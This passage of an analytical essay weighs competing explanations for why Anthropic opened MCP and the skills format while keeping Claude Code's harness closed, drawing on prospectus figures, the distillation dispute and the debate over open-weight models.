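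Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus, in the newsletter thezvi, that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. These conclusions are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated wish in 2023 not to advance the rate of progress. A company could want fast progress for itself and slower progress for everyone else, but that is a different aim, and much harder to distinguish from wanting to win.

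### Containing spillover

The case that Anthropic closes its harness to limit capability spillover needs four premises:

1. Anthropic thinks that faster progress by other developers is dangerous.
2. A harness adds a lot to what a model can do.
3. Closing one company's harness slows other developers down.
4. Anthropic will accept some commercial loss to slow them down.

Anthropic's public statements support the premise about danger, at least for developers in authoritarian countries. The premise about harnesses is weak, because Claude Code did barely better than a harness of about 100 lines in the best controlled study. Keeping Claude Code closed also seems unlikely to slow anyone down much while OpenAI gives away a comparable program. Anthropic has accepted commercial losses to restrict its models, but there is no sign that it has done so to restrict the harness.

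Containment is consistent with Anthropic's closed source code and takedown notices. But if it were the main reason, Anthropic would probably also have kept MCP and skills as private features of Claude, and withheld the SDK or limited it to vetted customers. Instead, it released MCP and skills openly and offered the SDK to the public.

A revised explanation, that Anthropic opens only the parts that add little capability, fits MCP, which mostly saves people the work of writing connectors, but it doesn't fit skills. Carefully chosen skills raised scores on one benchmark far more than Claude Code's harness did on another. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, the gain came from the skills' contents, not the file format, and Anthropic had neither result when it made its decisions. Even so, a company that sorted its tools by how much they help other developers would probably not have opened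 skills and kept the harness closed.

Another repair is to say that Anthropic wants to limit only the spillover that reaches its rivals. The SDK fits this version, because its terms forbid customers from building competing products. But most software companies keep their products away from competitors, so this version of containment predicts almost nothing beyond what an ordinary commercial motive would.

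### Free formats and a paid model

Economists call two goods complements when making one cheaper or better increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Anthropic sells the use of Claude, and a server that connects Claude to Slack, or a skill that teaches it a company's accounting rules, gives customers more reasons to use it and pay for more tokens. Other companies will write more servers and skills if the same work also reaches ChatGPT and Gemini users. Anthropic can therefore gain from opening the formats even though its rivals gain too.

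A company can open a protocol and still earn money on top of it. Nicolas (2026) points out in *The moat is moot* that email, HTTP and SMS are open protocols that underpin highly concentrated industries. The comparison is a bit generous to Anthropic, because most of the companies that came to dominate those industries didn't write the protocols.

This explanation accounts for MCP and skills, including the four document skills whose rights Anthropic reserved, since those belong to its own product. It accounts for the closed harness only if Claude Code wins or keeps customers in a way that a published version wouldn't.

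Observers disagree about that premise. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, Claude Code protects Anthropic from rivals better than its benchmark scores do. The note put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. It argued that businesses had built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they would keep it even if they switched models. Lasn argues instead that the model is the product, that every application is a wrapper around it, and that a customer can swap models in an afternoon.

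Figures in the prospectus coverage slightly support Lasn. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so customers evidently care a lot about having the newest model. However, many of them could have moved to a newer Claude without leaving Claude Code. The same article reports that open models handled over half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending. Some developers clearly do switch quickly, but those building on a platform that offers many companies' models are the most likely to do so.

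OpenAI is the biggest difficulty for this explanation. It also sells model access by the token and by subscription, and could try to hold customers with a closed harness, but it published the Codex harness under a licence that lets anyone connect it to another company's model. The commercial motive therefore doesn't explain much by itself.

The usual explanation would be that leaders and challengers face different incentives. Claude Code came out first and had customers to lose, while OpenAI had to win over developers who already used something else, and free code is a fairly cheap way to do that. The explanation also fits DeepSeek and SpaceX's AI business, which both published their agents' code while trying to catch up. It fits Google less well, because Google opened Gemini CLI and then moved consumers to a closed successor without having taken the lead. Anthropic also kept Claude Code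 closed in the third quarter of 2026, when, in Mowshowitz's judgement, it struggled relative to OpenAI. One bad quarter is a weak test, since a company can't take back an open-source licence on code that people already have, and would probably wait before granting one. But the distinction between leaders and challengers is an extra premise added after the fact to save the explanation, so it deserves less credit than it would if it had predicted the pattern.

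### Influence through standards

Anthropic might also open formats to shape how everyone's agents work. Whoever publishes the first usable standard chooses its defaults, and later developers mostly build on them. MCP, for example, makes the host application responsible for the user's consent. A company concerned about safety could hope rivals would adopt such practices along with the protocol. Rivals will adopt a standard only if they trust that its author can't turn it against them, so the author has a reason to hand it to a neutral body.

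If this explanation is right, Anthropic should have opened MCP and skills, donated them, and kept some of its people in senior positions. It has done all three for MCP and has also donated skills.

There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted to spread safety habits in particular. Neither MCP nor the skills format requires an agent to ask before it acts. If Anthropic had wanted other companies to copy its way of checking dangerous commands, it could have published that part of Claude Code. The donations are better evidence that it wanted technical influence, or wide adoption, which would also serve the commercial motive. The standards explanation does not explain the takedown notices or the SDK.

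### Safeguards and subscription prices

Some of Claude Code's code, such as the check for genuine requests and the decoy tools, protects Anthropic's other interests. These defences work better if outsiders can't read them, which is a reason to keep the source closed and remove leaked copies. The reason isn't very strong, because outsiders could easily avoid the decoys and could already work out most of what the program did.

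The price argument is based on the flat subscription fee. Anthropic can afford this fee if most subscribers use much less than the maximum, and it can control usage better when they all use its own harness. A rival harness that runs all night makes the flat fee harder to afford, so Anthropic wants subscribers to stay with Claude Code.

Figures from Anthropic's prospectus give a rough idea of what is at stake. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It also reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, which implies a cost of up to 50 cents per dollar of revenue. At those rates, if a subscriber pays $200 for a month and uses $1,000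 worth of Claude at API prices, serving that subscriber costs Anthropic between $150 and $500. The result ranges from a $50 profit to a $300 loss. A customer with an API key would pay $800 more for the same usage.

About 80% of first-half revenue, $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage, which leaves at most about $3.2 billion from subscriptions. That is enough to be worth protecting, but businesses with API keys can use any harness, so protecting subscription pricing can't explain why the harness is closed to them.

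The timing also fits poorly with the price argument. Anthropic had kept Claude Code's source closed for eleven months before it began rejecting subscription logins from rival harnesses. It enforces the rule on its own servers, and could do so even if the source were public. OpenAI also sells flat-price plans but published its harness. Price protection explains the 2026 fight over logins well, but it gives no reason to expect MCP or skills to be either open or closed. It only partly accounts for the terms on the SDK, because subscribers may still run their own scripts on it within their plan's limits.

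### Separate decisions

Anthropic may have no common policy on releases. MCP began with two engineers who wanted to connect AI applications to other software, and a connection standard that only one company may use is almost useless. Claude Code began as a separate product. When interviewers asked about its licence in 2025, the team gave mostly practical reasons for keeping it closed. Software is closed unless its owner grants a licence, so Claude Code could stay closed without anyone deciding to withhold it.

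The untidy details support this explanation better than the large choices do. They include the mixed licences in the skills repository, the misleading label on the Python SDK, hosting rules that fit awkwardly with the SDK instructions, and the separate usage credit that Anthropic paused on the day it was due to start. One person in charge of a single release policy would probably have fixed some of these.

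But the main division has held steady for two years. Anthropic has opened both formats that other people's software plugs into and has not published the source of any complete harness, whether Claude Code or Managed Agents. Senior management must also have approved giving MCP to a foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI. Separate teams with similar incentives could still have arrived at this division without a written rule. That makes the explanation hard to refute, which is also its main weakness, because it would fit the opposite pattern, an open Claude Code and a closed MCP, just as well.

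### Hits and misses

The table gives what one would have expected from each explanation before knowing the outcome.

| Explanation | MCP | Skills | Claude Code's source | Takedown notices | Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing spillover | Closed: miss | Closed: miss | Closed: hit | Yes: hit | None, or vetted users only: miss |
| Free formats, paid model | Open: hit | Open: hit | Closed, if the harness holds customers: hit | Yes: hit | Sold to developers: hit |
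| Influence through standards | Open: hit | Open: hit | Open, if anything: weak miss | No prediction | No prediction |
| Safeguards and subscription prices | No prediction | No prediction | Closed: hit | Yes: hit | Metered: partial hit |
| Separate decisions | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |

The commercial explanation fits the most facts, but it fits one of them only if the disputed premise about customers is true, and it does not easily account for the case of OpenAI. The explanations based on safeguards and prices account for details it leaves out, such as the login ban. Containment is the only explanation that clearly fails to fit three of the facts.

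The takedown notices give little reason to prefer one explanation over another. Axios reported that the leak exposed internal data on model performance as well as unreleased features, and CPO Magazine noted that it came before a planned share sale. Almost any company in that position would have tried to remove the copies, whatever its views on agents.

### How Anthropic protects the model

Anthropic has gone much further to protect its models than its harness, and it has explained why. Its most aggressive measures concern distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy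 ordinary customer could also reach. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in July that the company can often identify such accounts only after much of the copying has happened, which is easy to believe given that average.

Enforcing its terms also costs Anthropic money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking those terms, probably including AI labs that trained on Claude's answers. If the estimate applies to the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Closing these accounts would lose Anthropic some of that revenue, but it would also deprive competitors of a cheap way to catch up.

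Amodei set out the reasoning in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights are published) that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter opposing new restrictions on open-weight models, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison noted that the letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique.

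In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried mainly that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States, and secondarily about misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and so partly evade the chip controls.

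Anthropic also restricts access to Claude by region and doesn't sell to companies based in China. According to The Next Web, under Project Glasswing it gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, without sharing the weights.

Anthropic has taken no comparable steps with its agent tools, which Amodei doesn't mention in the reply. MCP's open-source licences cannot exclude anyone, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax may use the protocol as freely as any American company. Anthropic probably believes that most of the capability is in the model, as Boris Cherny said about Claude Code in 2025 and as the strategy quoted from the prospectus implies. If it believed that agent tooling was a large part of what makes Claude dangerous in the wrong hands, it would be strange to give MCP to the three labs it accuses of stealing from the model.

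Amodei wants developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, rather than assume the answer. By that standard, Anthropic would need evidence that a published harness makes attacks easier before it could justify keeping Claude Code closed on safety grounds. Such evidence might exist, particularly for cyberattacks that take many steps, but Anthropic hasn't offered it as its reason.

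### Critics and defenders

Some critics think Anthropic pushes AI forward too fast, while others think it shares too little. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the writer it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

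The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a longer list of complaints in October 2026, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. It includes deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. Calvin also objects that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety commitment, dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control.

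Calvin does not complain about MCP or skills, although the general charge applies to them quite well. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 statement, objected that the company had not discussed its own incentives or how its actions would affect other labs. MCP affected other labs within months, and Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to help frontier models in general. Someone who fears faster progress therefore has more reason to worry about what Anthropic gives away on purpose than about the closed harness or the leak. The size of the difference is uncertain, since OpenAI had a way of connecting models to tools before MCP, and developers would presumably have settled on a common standard eventually.

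The critics who want more openness are mainly interested in models too. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) accuses the company of refusing "to embrace openness and competition." Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the list of companies missing from the July letter was more interesting than the list of signatories, and tagged Claude. The point about competition has some force, because closed labs stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open models more closely, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes. But OpenAI, which opened its harness and signed the letter days later, had been giving policymakers similar warnings about powerful open models, so opening a harness evidently doesn't commit a company to supporting open models.

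Anthropic's main defender is Amodei, who answered Calvin at length. He cited Anthropic's support for export controls and SB 53, a California AI safety law; its strict filtering of biological content; its delay in releasing the model Mythos; and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost and does not think any of them was a scheme, though he suspects other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Overall, he thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough.

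Another defence comes from the 2023 statement, in which Anthropic argued that useful safety research requires very capable models, because some dangers appear only in them, and that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. This is a reasonable defence of building strong models, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should give connectors and file formats to its competitors. To justify that, Anthropic's defenders need either the commercial argument or a claim that common standards make agents safer.

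### Limits of inferring intent

Amodei told Calvin that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's good decisions. This is true, and one could just as easily suggest a safety motive for each of its restrictions. An action is evidence for one motive over another only if it would have been less likely under the other.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks containment and commerce are equally likely to be Anthropic's main motive. They think Anthropic would have sent takedown notices with 95% probability in either case, so the notices change nothing. If they think it would have sold the harness through an SDK with 20% probability under containment and 90% under commerce, the SDK moves the odds to 4.5 to 1 in favour of commerce, a probability of about 82%. With guesses of 50% and 70%, the probability would be only 58%. The SDK fairly clearly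 makes commerce more likely, but how much more depends on guesses about what a company with each motive would have done, and nobody has a good way to check those guesses.

Running the same calculation separately for MCP and skills would wrongly treat them as independent. MCP's success made Anthropic more likely to open the next format, whatever its original motive. The pattern may therefore contain only two or three separate pieces of evidence, rather than the five or six it appears to contain.

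The calculation also assumes a single main motive, but Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. An engineer might have wanted a useful protocol, a lawyer might have wanted to reserve every right by default, and an executive might have approved both for reasons neither knew. Commerce and caution may not be separate motives at Anthropic either. Calvin's list includes a remark he attributes to the company, that "you can't do safety from second place." Someone who believes that would see keeping customers away from rivals as part of making AI safe, so no release decision could show whether they cared more about commerce or safety.

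Anthropic has its own incentives when it explains its decisions publicly. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so its statements about what safety measures might cost are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Decisions that lose a company money are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies and by delaying Mythos. A purely commercial company would have been less likely to do so, which is decent evidence that Anthropic limits the spread of its models partly for other reasons. By contrast, closing the harness has lost it some goodwill among developers, but no known revenue. Evidence of containment would be something like Anthropic refusing the SDK to a paying customer that didn't compete with it, because that customer's agents would have revealed too much to other developers.
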